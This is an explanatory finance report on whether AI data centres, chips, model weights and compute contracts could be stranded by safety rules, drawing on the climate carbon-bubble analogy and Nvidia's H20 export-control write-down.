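# Could frontier AI investments become stranded assets under stricter safety rules?

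## What it means for an AI investment to be stranded

A stranded asset loses much of its value before the end of its expected life because of an outside change. The usual example is a coal-fired power station. If its owner expects to run it for forty years and the government closes it after fifteen, the owner loses twenty-five years of expected income. The term became common in debates on climate policy, alongside "transition risk", which means the risk of financial loss from society's response to a danger, such as rules, lawsuits or changed demand, rather than from the danger itself. Transition risk includes a tax that makes a factory unprofitable, but not a flood that ruins it.

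Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same issue because building it now takes a great deal of physical capital. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, need large amounts of computing capacity, or compute, for training (building the model) and inference (running the finished model for users). Some governments and researchers fear that such models could help attackers or escape human control, and have proposed safety rules that range from tests before release to legal limits on training. A strict enough rule could leave data centres, chips and finished models without the work their owners built or bought them to do.

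Rules are one of several causes of stranding. Newer chips routinely strand older ones because each generation does more work for the same electricity. Cheaper models could likewise strand expensive ones. The European Central Bank (ECB) named this threat to AI valuations in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Investments can also be stranded when demand falls short. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, recalls that telecom companies in the late 1990s laid far more network than customers then wanted. Many of them went bankrupt, and demand later caught up. The question of whether safety rules could strand AI investments concerns only the losses that rules would add to these.

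The telecom case also shows that an owner can lose everything on an asset that stays useful. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models investors who overvalue AI capital for a time. In the model, prices later fall, but the capital stays in place and raises wages if enough of it was there before the correction. After a price correction, a new owner can buy a working data centre at a lower price and keep using it, whereas a safety rule may forbid the work itself, whoever owns the building.

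### Chips, buildings, weights and contracts

Chips and servers have the shortest lives of the physical assets. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia is the leading designer. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, buy GPUs in bulk. So do neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips and often borrow money to buy them. Owners spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. If the chip proves to be worth less than its value in the accounts, the owner must record the difference as a loss, called a write-down.

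The number of years over which companies should depreciate their servers is disputed, and the choice has a large effect on reported profit. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft lengthened their depreciation schedules from three or four years in 2017 to six years by 2023. Amazon's move from five years to six in 2024 cut that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion and added $2.5 billion to net income, according to the filings in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. A year later, Amazon returned some of its servers to five years because of a faster pace of technology development, a reason quoted in Clapham's *Amazon’s AI Reality Check* (2025). Meta instead extended the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in 2025, which lowered depreciation by $2.29 billion in nine months, according to a second Hudson Labs compilation.

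The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips last two to three years and that depreciating them over longer periods would inflate the big cloud companies' earnings by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they stay in service that long. The National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) describes both positions and notes that US accounting rules let each company estimate the life of its own equipment, so two companies can comply while assigning different lives to similar hardware.

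Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, estimates that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, earned $36,000 in its second year and lost $4,400 in its fourth (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*). He concludes that AI hardware has an economic life of about three years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, maintains that it is five or six.

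Part of this disagreement is about what "life" means. Brightman counts a chip as finished when its revenue no longer covers running costs, the cost of capital and a share of the purchase price. But the purchase price has already been spent, so the owner of a four-year-old chip will keep running it as long as it brings in more than its electricity and upkeep cost. Jassy's figure fits that behaviour better. Brightman has the stronger case where electricity is scarce, because an old chip takes up power that a new one would use far more productively. The relevant measure for stranding is the cash a chip would still have earned, which probably falls steeply in the first three years and then trails off. Resale prices fit this pattern, with the National Law Review piece citing reports of three-year-old H100 systems selling at less than half the price of new ones.

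SiliconANGLE argues against a two-to-three-year life for chips on the grounds that hardware bought for training later serves inference. This is a case of redeployment, which means moving a chip or building from a barred use to a permitted one. A rule against very large training runs would still allow this. The price is less certain, since every owner under the rule would be offering the same kind of chip to the same inference customers at once. Chip designers would bear some of the loss if prices fell. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese account of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report, notes that GPU makers often guarantee the residual value of chips that their customers pledge as collateral, so the maker pays if the chips fetch less than an agreed sum.

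Buildings last much longer. Slok (2026), in a paper for the ECB's forum on central banking, assumes a useful life of 20 years for a data centre and argues that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are well suited to financing one because their own obligations run as long. The power supply may hold its value longest, because grid connections are now the main bottleneck in adding compute. A building with a good connection can house ordinary cloud services or another company's servers, though this depends heavily on its location. According to London Business School's *AI infrastructure*, investors are concentrating on major cities, where other tenants exist if AI demand falls short, and are warier of secondary markets. A remote campus that one company designed for training has fewer alternative uses.

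Data centres are often owned and used by different companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that Meta's $27 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital held 80%. The arrangement kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. Bondholders lent at 6.58%, a high rate for A+ rated bonds.

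Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, usually belong to the company that trained them and have no standard accounting life. US accounting rules generally require companies to expense research and development in the year they spend the money, so a developer that trains its own model records little or no asset for it. A regulator could therefore bar a model with billions of dollars of expected sales without causing any write-down at the developer. The loss would instead lower the developer's share price, and through it the profits of companies that own stakes in the developer. Lichtenberg, citing the ECB's analysis, notes that Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon book gains when their stakes in the AI developer Anthropic rise in value. Weights have few alternative uses, though depending on how a rule is worded, the developer might keep the model for internal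 work, sell it to approved customers or use its answers to train a smaller model that the rule permits. Their commercial life is short even without a ban, because a better model from a rival or from the developer itself usually arrives within months.

Some AI investments take the form of long contracts to buy compute. In a take-or-pay contract, the customer promises to pay for capacity whether or not it uses the capacity. A lease works similarly, and under US rules a company does not record a lease as a liability until the building or equipment goes into use. Until then the contract has a term but no accounting life. The contract is an obligation for the customer and an asset for the data-centre owner, who borrows against it from banks, bond investors and private credit funds. If a safety rule blocked the planned use, the customer could use the capacity for something else or try to sublet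 it. Whether the rule would release the customer from paying depends on the contract's wording, particularly any clause about changes in the law. If such a clause releases the customer, the loss passes to the owner and then to the lenders; otherwise the customer bears it.

### How much money is at stake in 2026

Estimates of yearly spending vary with what the estimator includes. Tully cites Bloomberg's figure of $650 billion for AI capital spending in 2026, up from $250 billion in 2024. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, cite a Goldman Sachs model that gives about $765 billion for 2026 and $1.6 trillion a year by 2031. Croucher reports that the ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* cites forecasts that capital spending by the biggest US technology companies will total about $5.5 trillion by 2030. Companies have not yet spent most of that money, so a rule that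 came soon could still stop it from becoming a stranded asset.

The ECB also found that free cash flow, the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital spending, turned negative in 2026 for most US hyperscalers. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, had argued that investment on this scale would push firms from funding it with operating cash flow to borrowing, with private credit playing a growing part.

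In a November report, the Federal Reserve found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). This debt made up about 31% of the year's investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6%.

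Big technology companies' contractual commitments are larger than their debt. At seven of these companies, the Fed counted more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet started and more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. The ECB, using a different method and a sample that includes Anthropic, counted over $4 trillion. The Fed and ECB totals overlap, so they should not be added together. The Fed also warns that its figures are undiscounted (a dollar due in ten years counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow) and not directly comparable with debt. They are closer to a ceiling on what the companies might owe than to a forecast.

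It is only partly known who would lose if those promises went bad. Developers borrow against the leases, and the Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit vehicles hold the riskier slices of that debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-center developers, utilities and related borrowers. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that selloffs get worse when investors cannot tell who holds the risk.

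Interest is still a small cost for the largest builders. The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI debt just hit $350bn* puts the combined interest bill of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $10 billion for 2025, while Google alone had a cash flow of roughly $64 billion in a single quarter. The ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations. A hyperscaler could probably absorb the loss of one training site out of its profits, but a neocloud that borrowed to buy the same chips might default, leaving its lenders with collateral that the rule had made harder to rent out.

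### Measuring what a rule destroys

The loss to an owner is the value the asset would have had without the rule, minus its best value under the rule, minus any compensation:

S = V₀ − V₁ − C

Here S is the stranded value, V₀ the value without the rule, V₁ the value in the best use that the rule still allows, and C the compensation. Before a rule exists, its expected loss is that amount times the probability p that the rule takes effect:

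E = p × S

Most mistakes arise in estimating V₀, which must already allow for ageing, newer chips and the chance of weak demand. Otherwise, losses that would have happened anyway are attributed to the rule. Suppose a company depreciates chips over six years, Brightman is right that they are worth almost nothing after three, and a rule bars their use at the end of the third year. The company writes off half the purchase price and names the rule as the reason, although the rule destroyed almost no value. It is the same mistake to treat a general fall in share prices, such as the sell-off of November 2026, as the cost of regulation.

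S can be negative. A rule that stopped new data centres would make capacity scarcer, so the owners of existing ones would gain. Compensation reduces the owner's loss but not society's, because taxpayers bear the compensated part.

In a hypothetical example, a company owns a training site with $100 million of chips and a $100 million building with its power supply. The chips lose value evenly over five years, and the building and power supply over twenty. A new rule then bars large training runs. The best remaining use is inference, in which both assets are worth 60% of their previous value, and the government pays $10 million in compensation. If the rule takes effect on the day the site opens, V₀ is $200 million, V₁ is $120 million and the stranded value, after compensation, is $70 million. If investors had put the chance of the rule at 20%, the expected loss beforehand was $14 million.

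Investors who hold that belief will already pay $14 million less for the site. When the rule arrives, the price falls by only the remaining $56 million of the rule's cost. If they had thought the rule 90% likely, the final fall would be only $7 million. Estimating a rule's cost from the price move on the day of its announcement therefore requires first working out how much of that cost investors already expected.

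### Early warning and the age of the asset

A rule that people expect years ahead strands less investment than a sudden one, partly because assets wear out in the meantime. The losses in the made-up example, excluding compensation and interest, change with the starting date as follows (in millions of dollars).

| Rule takes effect | Chips: value left | Chips: loss | Building: value left | Building: loss | Total loss |
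|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| After 2 years | 60 | 24 | 90 | 36 | 60 |
| After 4 years | 20 | 8 | 80 | 32 | 40 |
| After 6 years | 0 | 0 | 70 | 28 | 28 |

Delaying the rule by four years removes four-fifths of the loss on the chips but only one-fifth of the loss on the building, because by then the chips are near the end of their useful life and the building has sixteen years left. If Brightman is right that chips last three years, the loss on them would shrink even faster with delay.

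The table assumes that the company buys nothing new, which holds only if it sees the rule coming. If it doesn't, it might spend another $100 million on chips at the end of year three. When the rule takes effect a year later, those chips would be worth $80 million and would lose $32 million of that. With warning, the company would have bought fewer chips, or chips better suited to inference, and it might have built the next site near a city with other tenants. Delay without warning therefore does little to protect chips bought before the rule takes effect, although it does protect those the company already owns.

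This matters a great deal in a boom, when most equipment is new. Big technology companies spent over $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to London Business School. Combined with Bloomberg's estimates for 2024 and 2026, that figure implies that about half of the three years' spending falls in 2026. A sudden rule would hit the stock of chips near its peak value. But Brightman estimates that only about a third of hyperscalers' hardware spending goes to expansion and the rest replaces older equipment. If that is right, a company with three or four years' notice could eliminate much of its exposure by not replacing chips as they age.

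Long contracts give no such way out. A company that has promised to pay for ten years of compute still owes six years of payments after a four-year delay, so its position is closer to the building owner's than to the chip owner's. Long-lived assets are also exposed to political change for more years. If the made-up rule had a 5% chance of arriving in any year, it would have a 23% chance of arriving within the chips' five years and a 64% chance within the building's twenty.

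## The carbon bubble argument and its transfer to AI

The idea that safety rules could strand the assets of a whole industry comes from climate finance. In 2011 Carbon Tracker, a London non-profit that studies how investors treat climate policy, argued that limits on global warming would leave much of the world's coal, oil and gas unburned, and that fossil-fuel companies were therefore overvalued. Investors and campaigners call this claim the carbon bubble. In March 2026 Thomä and Caldecott, two specialists in climate finance, proposed an AI version, the Silicon Bubble. The carbon claim is fifteen years old, so readers can see which parts held up before applying them to AI.

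### Carbon Tracker's arithmetic

Warming depends, to a first approximation, on the total amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) people emit. Any temperature target therefore implies a maximum total, called a carbon budget. Carbon Tracker's *Unburnable Carbon* (2011) starts from a budget calculated by the Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre. Under that budget, the world could emit 886 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2000 and 2050 and have an 80% chance of staying below 2 °C of warming, the limit governments endorsed at the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún.

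Fossil fuels had already used up 282 billion tonnes of this budget in the first decade, and changes in land use another 39 billion, which left about 565 billion. Burning all proven reserves (the coal, oil and gas that owners are 90% certain of extracting) would release 2,795 billion tonnes, almost five times as much:

565 ÷ 2,795 ≈ 20%

Only a fifth of the reserves could be burned by 2050, unless power stations and factories captured the CO2 instead of releasing it.

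Carbon Tracker then applied the same fraction to the stock market. The 100 largest listed coal companies and the 100 largest listed oil and gas companies held reserves equal to 745 billion tonnes of CO2. A fifth of that is 149 billion tonnes, so up to 80% of their reserves could become stranded. Investors valued the 200 companies at $7.42 trillion in February 2011.

The 80% figure is based on every owner having to leave the same share in the ground, which no actual policy would bring about. A carbon tax, for example, would push out coal before gas, and expensive oil before cheap oil. State-owned companies, which hold a large part of the world's reserves, might also burn more than their share and leave less for listed companies.

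In *Unburnable Carbon 2013*, Leaton, Ranger and colleagues (2013) recalculated the carbon budget by assuming deeper cuts in other greenhouse gases such as methane. Their budget was 900 billion tonnes for an 80% chance of staying below 2 °C and 1,075 billion for a 50% chance. These larger budgets would let the world burn roughly a third of total reserves, which they now put at 2,860 billion tonnes. They concluded that 60–80% of listed companies' reserves were unburnable. Carbon capture made little difference, since even an idealised programme would add only 125 billion tonnes to the budget by 2050.

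The carbon bubble argument also extended from existing reserves to new spending. The 200 companies had allocated up to $674 billion in the previous year to finding and developing more fossil fuel. At that rate, they would spend more than $6 trillion over a decade. If the carbon budget held, much of that money would go to reserves that nobody could use.

The bank HSBC, whose analysis Leaton and colleagues cite, estimated that a low-emissions scenario could cut the share value of fossil-fuel companies by 40–60%, a smaller proportion than the reserves at risk. This is probably partly because coal made up just over half of the listed companies' potential emissions in 2011 but brought in much less revenue per tonne of CO2 than oil. At that year's prices (about $110 for a barrel of oil and $120 for a tonne of coal), the figure for coal was roughly a fifth of that for oil. A policy that closed coal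 mines first would therefore leave a lot of carbon unburned but cause comparatively small financial losses.

Unburnable reserves make fossil fuel companies overvalued only if governments will enforce the target and investors have failed to allow for that. Leaton and colleagues argued that neither share prices nor credit ratings systematically reflected the risk. In the formula E = p × S, Carbon Tracker roughly estimated S, the loss if the rule takes effect, and claimed that investors were setting p, the chance that it does, close to zero.

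### Later estimates of the loss

McGlade and Ekins (2015), in *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming*, replaced the equal shares with a cost calculation. They took a budget of about 1,100 billion tonnes for 2011 to 2050, around a third of what reserves held. They used an integrated assessment model, which links the energy economy to the climate, to find the cheapest mix of fuels that would meet the world's energy needs within the budget. According to a summary by the investor network PRI, a third of oil reserves, half of gas and more than 80% of coal should stay unused until at least 2050.

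That result confirms Carbon Tracker's 80% figure for coal, but its figure for oil is less than half as high. Allowing for carbon capture barely changed McGlade and Ekins's results, because the technology was expensive, would start only in 2025 and could expand only at a limited rate, according to the passage quoted in Carbon Brief's *Meeting two degree climate target means 80 per cent of world's coal*.

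In *Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil-fuel assets*, Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues (2018) simulated the world economy and its energy technologies and estimated a discounted loss of global wealth of $1–4 trillion. According to Cambridge Econometrics' *Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil fuel assets*, part of this loss would happen even without new climate policies, because clean technology was getting cheaper. Policies to meet the 2 °C target would add to it. So would a "sell-out", in which low-cost producers in OPEC, the oil exporters' group, keep pumping as demand falls and push the price below what high-cost producers need. Importers such as China and the European Union would gain from cheaper energy, while exporters such as the United States, Canada and Russia would lose.

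The Mercure range includes losses that technology would have caused even without climate rules, so it is not an estimate of what those rules cost. The Independent's *Green technology to burst 'carbon bubble' in catastrophe for fossil-fuel economies* noted that the forecast conflicted with that of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which then expected fossil-fuel prices to rise steadily until 2040.

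Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2022), in *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, asked who would bear the losses from stranded assets. They first valued 43,439 oil and gas production assets as if investors expected high demand for these fuels. They then valued them as if investors had come to believe that governments would meet climate targets already written into law in Europe and East Asia. Discounted future profits were more than $1 trillion lower in the second case, and UMass Amherst, where Semieniuk worked, put the loss at $1.4 trillion. The researchers traced the losses through the shareholdings of 1.8 million companies to the final owners.

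Semieniuk and colleagues found that most of the loss would fall on private investors, overwhelmingly in rich countries, and that much of it would reach them through pension funds. More than 15% of the global risk moves from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, to investors within it. But the trillion-dollar estimate depends on the assets' initial valuation, and would be smaller if investors had already stopped expecting high demand for fossil fuels.

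Estimates for power stations are smaller because they count the unused life of existing plants, not future profits from fuel. *Concentration of asset owners exposed to power sector stranded assets* estimates that matching the IEA's Sustainable Development Scenario would mean retiring almost 2.8 terawatts of fossil-fuel plants early between 2021 and 2050, stranding more than $500 billion. For coal plants alone, *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* puts the loss at $164.5 billion between 2025 and 2034 on a path to 1.5 °C.

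These losses can happen gradually. In the model of *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026), a permanent climate policy lowers the value of fuel still in the ground, so companies extract and explore less. Stranding occurs as the industry shrinks and owners stop replacing what they use. The word "bubble" suggests a more abrupt loss, which would require investors to be wrong for a long time and then change their minds together.

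### The industry's reply, and what happened next

ExxonMobil answered the carbon bubble argument in March 2014, in a report published after shareholders pressed it to disclose its carbon risk. It said it was confident that none of its reserves were or would become stranded. Its proven reserves amounted to about sixteen years of production, it expected world energy demand to grow by about a third by 2040, and it judged that governments were highly unlikely to cut emissions as steeply as the 2 °C target required. In September 2014 the consultancy IHS argued that most of an oil company's value lies in its proven reserves, and that companies would sell about 90% of those within ten to fifteen years, before strict limits were likely to take effect.

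Discounting strengthens the IHS point. Suppose an oil field yields the same output and income every year for forty years, and investors discount future income at 10% a year. The first fifteen years account for 37.5% of the oil but 78% of the field's initial value. A ban on production from year sixteen would therefore leave 62.5% of the oil in the ground but cost the owner only 22% of that value.

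The reply is weaker against the complaint about new spending. A company can sell all its current reserves in time and still waste money on new ones, particularly on projects such as oil sands that take decades to pay back. ExxonMobil's answer to this complaint relied entirely on its forecast that demand would persist and policy would stay weak.

Coal companies failed first. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest US producers, filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, January 2016 and April 2016. All three had borrowed heavily around 2011 to buy rivals, betting on Chinese demand for steelmaking coal. The price of that coal then fell by about three-quarters, while cheap gas from fracking was replacing coal in US power stations. Trevor Houser and colleagues at Columbia University estimated in 2017 that cheap gas caused about half of the fall in US coal use, and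 environmental rules a far smaller part. Peabody left bankruptcy in 2017 with its mines still running, but its old shares were worthless.

Oil companies followed in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand and BP, Shell and ExxonMobil each wrote down their assets by close to $20 billion. BP lowered its forecast of oil prices up to 2050, partly because it expected the pandemic to speed up the shift to cleaner energy. The French company Total went furthest in accepting Carbon Tracker's argument. It classed assets with high costs and more than twenty years of reserves as stranded, found two Canadian oil-sands projects that fitted this definition, and wrote about $7 billion off the value of its Canadian oil sands.

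Two years later, Russia's invasion of Ukraine sent prices up, and the same companies made record profits. ExxonMobil earned nearly $56 billion in 2022 and Shell nearly $40 billion. An investor who had sold because of the write-downs would have missed those profits.

Carbon Tracker was right that investors can badly overvalue a fossil-fuel industry, and that long-lived, high-cost projects are the main concern. The oil-sands write-down is close to what it predicted. The industry was right about demand and, so far, about governments, since the world emitted more CO2 from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 2011. The bubble argument was always conditional on governments enforcing the target, and they mostly haven't. The events of 2022 therefore don't refute it, but they show how costly it can be to act early on a policy that doesn't come. The coal bankruptcies are better evidence about debt than about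 regulation. Shareholders lost everything because their companies had borrowed at the top of the market, which many neoclouds also risk doing.

### The central banks' scenario grid

Financial supervisors took up the question without settling who was right. In 2017 a group of central banks and supervisors founded the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), which publishes scenarios that banks and insurers can use to test how much they could lose. The scenarios are arranged along two axes, transition risk and physical risk (damage from floods, heat and other effects of warming).

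An orderly transition, in the network's sense, starts early and tightens gradually, so both risks stay fairly low. In a disorderly one, governments act late or unevenly and then have to act sharply. In the network's "Delayed Transition" scenario, for example, emissions fall only after 2030, and carbon prices then rise steeply. In the "too little, too late" category, policies arrive late and differ between countries, so companies bear the cost of the rules and the world still warms dangerously. The "hot house world" category has weak policies, low transition risk and severe physical damage.

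The network does not attach probabilities to these scenarios. A supervisor can still use them to test whether a bank would survive each one, but an investor needs probabilities to decide what an oil company is worth today. The orderly and disorderly scenarios can reach a similar temperature, but the disorderly one destroys more value because owners get less warning.

### The Silicon Bubble

Thomä co-founded Theia Finance Labs, a Berlin research group, and Caldecott directs the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group. Both worked on carbon risk for years before turning to AI. They start from a set of "Silicon Boundaries", thresholds at which AI and related technologies, including social media, destabilise society more than they benefit it. The term is modelled on planetary boundaries, the limits that environmental scientists propose for processes such as climate change and species loss. A first version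 of the framework sorts the boundaries into nine categories, from political stability to physical and mental health. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* lists 45 individual boundaries.

The Silicon Bubble applies Carbon Tracker's argument to AI. If society decides to stay within the boundaries, some of the compute that companies plan to build may become stranded. Thomä and Caldecott estimate that the technology sector is worth two to three times as much as the carbon-bubble companies were when Carbon Tracker first published, which would be roughly $15 trillion to $22 trillion based on the 2011 total. They also estimate that financial markets expect technology companies to capture more than two-thirds of all growth in stock-market earnings over the next five years.

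These figures measure how much money is exposed, not how much would be lost. Carbon Tracker had numbers for both fossil fuel reserves and the carbon budget. The March report reprints Carbon Tracker's carbon budget chart beside a chart of compute, but the compute chart gives no number for either the planned or the safe amount.

The four scenarios use the NGFS grid, with the harm AI does to society in place of physical risk.

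| Transition risk | Danger itself | Climate grid | Silicon Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Orderly | Goldilocks: benefits outweigh the harms |
| High | Low | Disorderly | Luddite: rules, backlash and poor economics hold AI back |
| Low | High | Hot house world | Gilded Cage: AI does serious harm, and a two-tier economy emerges |
| High | High | Too little, too late | Icarus: harm and investment losses arrive together |

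The climate and AI grids match less closely than the table suggests. In the climate grid, both risks stay low in an orderly transition because governments act early. In the AI grid's Goldilocks scenario, they stay low mainly because the dangers turn out to be overblown or the technology more than makes up for them. Thomä and Caldecott add that such an outcome is unlikely without collective effort, but the AI grid has no box for a world in which the danger is real and timely rules contain it at modest cost, which is the case an investor would need to judge the effect of a well-designed safety rule.

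The high-risk boxes also mix different causes of loss. Luddite combines regulation with consumer backlash and bad economics. In Icarus, nobody constrains AI, and technology shares fall because the resulting harm wrecks the economy. Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, defines transition risk as the chance that AI-related investments lose value. This is wider than the usual meaning, which is losses from society's response to a danger, and it would include the dotcom crash. The scenarios are therefore useful for testing whether a portfolio could survive a downturn in AI, but much less useful for estimating how much of the downturn a safety rule would have caused.

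Thomä and Caldecott concede that the science linking compute to social harm is not settled, and that the relation is much less linear than for carbon and depends on how people use the technology and how society responds. They also concede that nobody knows at what level the total costs of the silicon economy outweigh its benefits. They think this level differs between kinds of use, so it might be desirable to limit compute for personal consumption while expanding it for health care. In the launch statement, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Thomä called the shifting thresholds "the crucial difference" from planetary boundaries, which are fixed by physics.

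Published discussion of the Silicon Bubble has so far come mainly from the two men and their own institutes. In October they produced fifteen questions on which investors might reasonably disagree, and in November an assessment of Anthropic. They judged that Anthropic's business touches 20 of the 45 boundaries, and that its record may ease the pressure on four of these, may add to it on eight and is mixed on the other eight. These exercises help investors compare companies but do not supply a limit, and the programme is still working on thresholds. It also plans to analyse "pricing gaps", the differences between market prices and the values its scenarios imply.

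### Is there a compute budget?

The carbon budget works because a tonne of CO2 warms the planet by about the same amount whoever emits it, and because governments had agreed on a temperature limit. AI has neither a physical constant that links compute to harm nor an international agreement on how much harm is too much. The March report's comparison chart gives a limit of 1.5 °C for carbon and question marks for silicon.

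A compute budget would also be hard to keep fixed. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a limit that blocked dangerous models one year might allow them a few years later. Regulators would have to lower the limit over time or restrict something other than compute. Better safeguards, however, could justify raising the limit. Thomä and Caldecott argue that strong regulation, training and robust institutions increase the amount of AI a society can absorb.

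Carbon capture was supposed to expand the budget for burning fossil fuels but added little to it. Safeguards might expand the permitted use of AI much more, because they consist largely of software, testing and staff instead of thousands of new industrial plants. If so, some safety rules would reduce stranding. A testing regime that made governments comfortable with powerful models could protect the value of the data centres that run them, whereas an accident in an unregulated industry could lead to a ban. The carbon argument has no real counterpart to this possibility, because every tonne of fuel burned uses up part of the budget unless somebody captures the CO2.

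Because AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget, analysts are limited in what they can claim about the whole industry. They can still make estimates for particular rules, such as a legal cap on the compute used in one training run.

### Does harm depend on the amount of compute?

The same data centre can be used to screen X-rays for cancer or write fraudulent emails. For most of the harms on the Silicon Boundaries list, including addiction, disinformation and job losses, total compute is a poor guide to the damage. A government that wanted to reduce these harms would regulate products through age limits, bans on certain uses and liability for certain outcomes. The loss would fall on the companies selling the products, and the chips would mostly be used for other customers.

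Quantity matters more for the risks at the frontier, because more training compute tends to produce more capable models. Some of the most serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or systems that escape human control, grow with capability. Training compute is a reasonable proxy for these risks, much as tonnes of coal are for warming, though its relationship to them changes over time. The carbon analogy is therefore strongest for the largest training runs and weakest for everyday use of AI by hundreds of millions of people.

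### Can the compute go elsewhere?

Coal has almost no use except burning, so a strict climate rule leaves the owner of a coal seam with very little. Chips barred from frontier training can still be used for inference, and a rough calculation shows how far the price might fall if they all switched at once.

Suppose a rule bars training runs above a certain size, which had been using 30% of the world's AI compute, and all of that compute moves to permitted work. Permitted work then has to absorb 43% more compute than before, so the price must fall until customers want that much. If a 1% fall in price raises demand by 1%, the price of compute drops by 30%. If demand responds twice as strongly, the price drops by only 16%, and if it responds half as strongly, by 51%. Every owner of AI chips would bear this loss, including those who had never trained a model.

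The loss is also temporary if demand is growing. In a market where customers want 43% more compute each year at an unchanged price, one year's growth would return the price to its earlier level. Coal owners could not have waited out a climate rule, since it would shrink their market permanently. The loss to AI investors would not be temporary if a rule or a public backlash stopped both large training runs and growth in the use of AI.

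Capacity that nobody wants at first may also find users later, as the telecom networks of the 1990s did. According to Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, the economist Carlota Perez holds that the money-losing investments of a bubble lay the groundwork for the productive years after it.

### Do chips age too fast to be stranded?

In 2014, the oil industry replied to the carbon bubble argument that companies would sell most of their reserves before any strict rule arrived. That reply fits AI chips better than it fitted oil, because most AI chips will earn nearly all they ever will within three to six years.

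The complaint about continued spending also applies to AI. Bloomberg estimates AI capital spending in 2026 at $650 billion, which before inflation is close to the $674 billion that worried Carbon Tracker in 2013. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest frontier developers plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits. But a company that expects a rule can do what the fossil-fuel companies do in the 2026 climate model and let its stock of chips shrink by not replacing them.

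This works only if the warning comes in time. Climate policy gave owners decades of notice, because the worst damage lay decades ahead. A 2026 essay in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, calls AI "climate change on steroids", a global and possibly irreversible danger that some experts expect within the next several years. The essay does not discuss stranded assets, but the difference in speed matters a great deal for them, because a government that reacts to a serious accident will not phase in its rules over twenty years. AI policy looks more likely than climate policy to end up in the disorderly corner of the NGFS grid, where even three-year-old chips can lose money.

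Long contracts also affect how companies behave before any rule exists. Caldecott (2026), in *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*, reports that Anthropic has committed several hundred billion dollars to computing capacity before it has the revenue to pay for it, and observes that this gives it an incentive to fill the capacity. These commitments are in tension with Anthropic's public support for industry-wide limits on the pace of AI development.

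Climate policy has faced the same problem. According to the study of power plants, where a few owners would bear most of the stranding, they may organise to block the rule. In the formula for expected loss, p then depends on S, because the more value a rule would destroy, the harder the owners will fight it and the less likely it becomes. This gives investors some protection, but it is also a reason for anyone who thinks AI may need strict rules later to act before companies sign more of these contracts.

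## Chip stocks hit by export controls

US export controls on AI chips are a better test of the stranding argument than climate policy, which governments have rarely enforced strictly enough. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell their most advanced AI chips to China, and the US government has tightened and loosened the requirement several times. A change in April 2025 made billions of dollars' worth of finished chips almost unsaleable within a week, and Nvidia recorded the cost in its accounts.

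### The H20 write-down

The 2022 export controls blocked Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so it built slightly restricted versions, the A800 and H800, for Chinese customers. When a stricter rule stopped those sales in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 solely for China. The H20 calculated slowly enough to stay under the new limit but had enough fast memory to run trained models well.

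On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export its H20 chip to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, covering finished inventory, orders already placed with suppliers and related reserves. Six weeks later, Nvidia (2025) recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of the quarter's revenue. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said the charge was smaller than expected because the company could reuse some of the materials.

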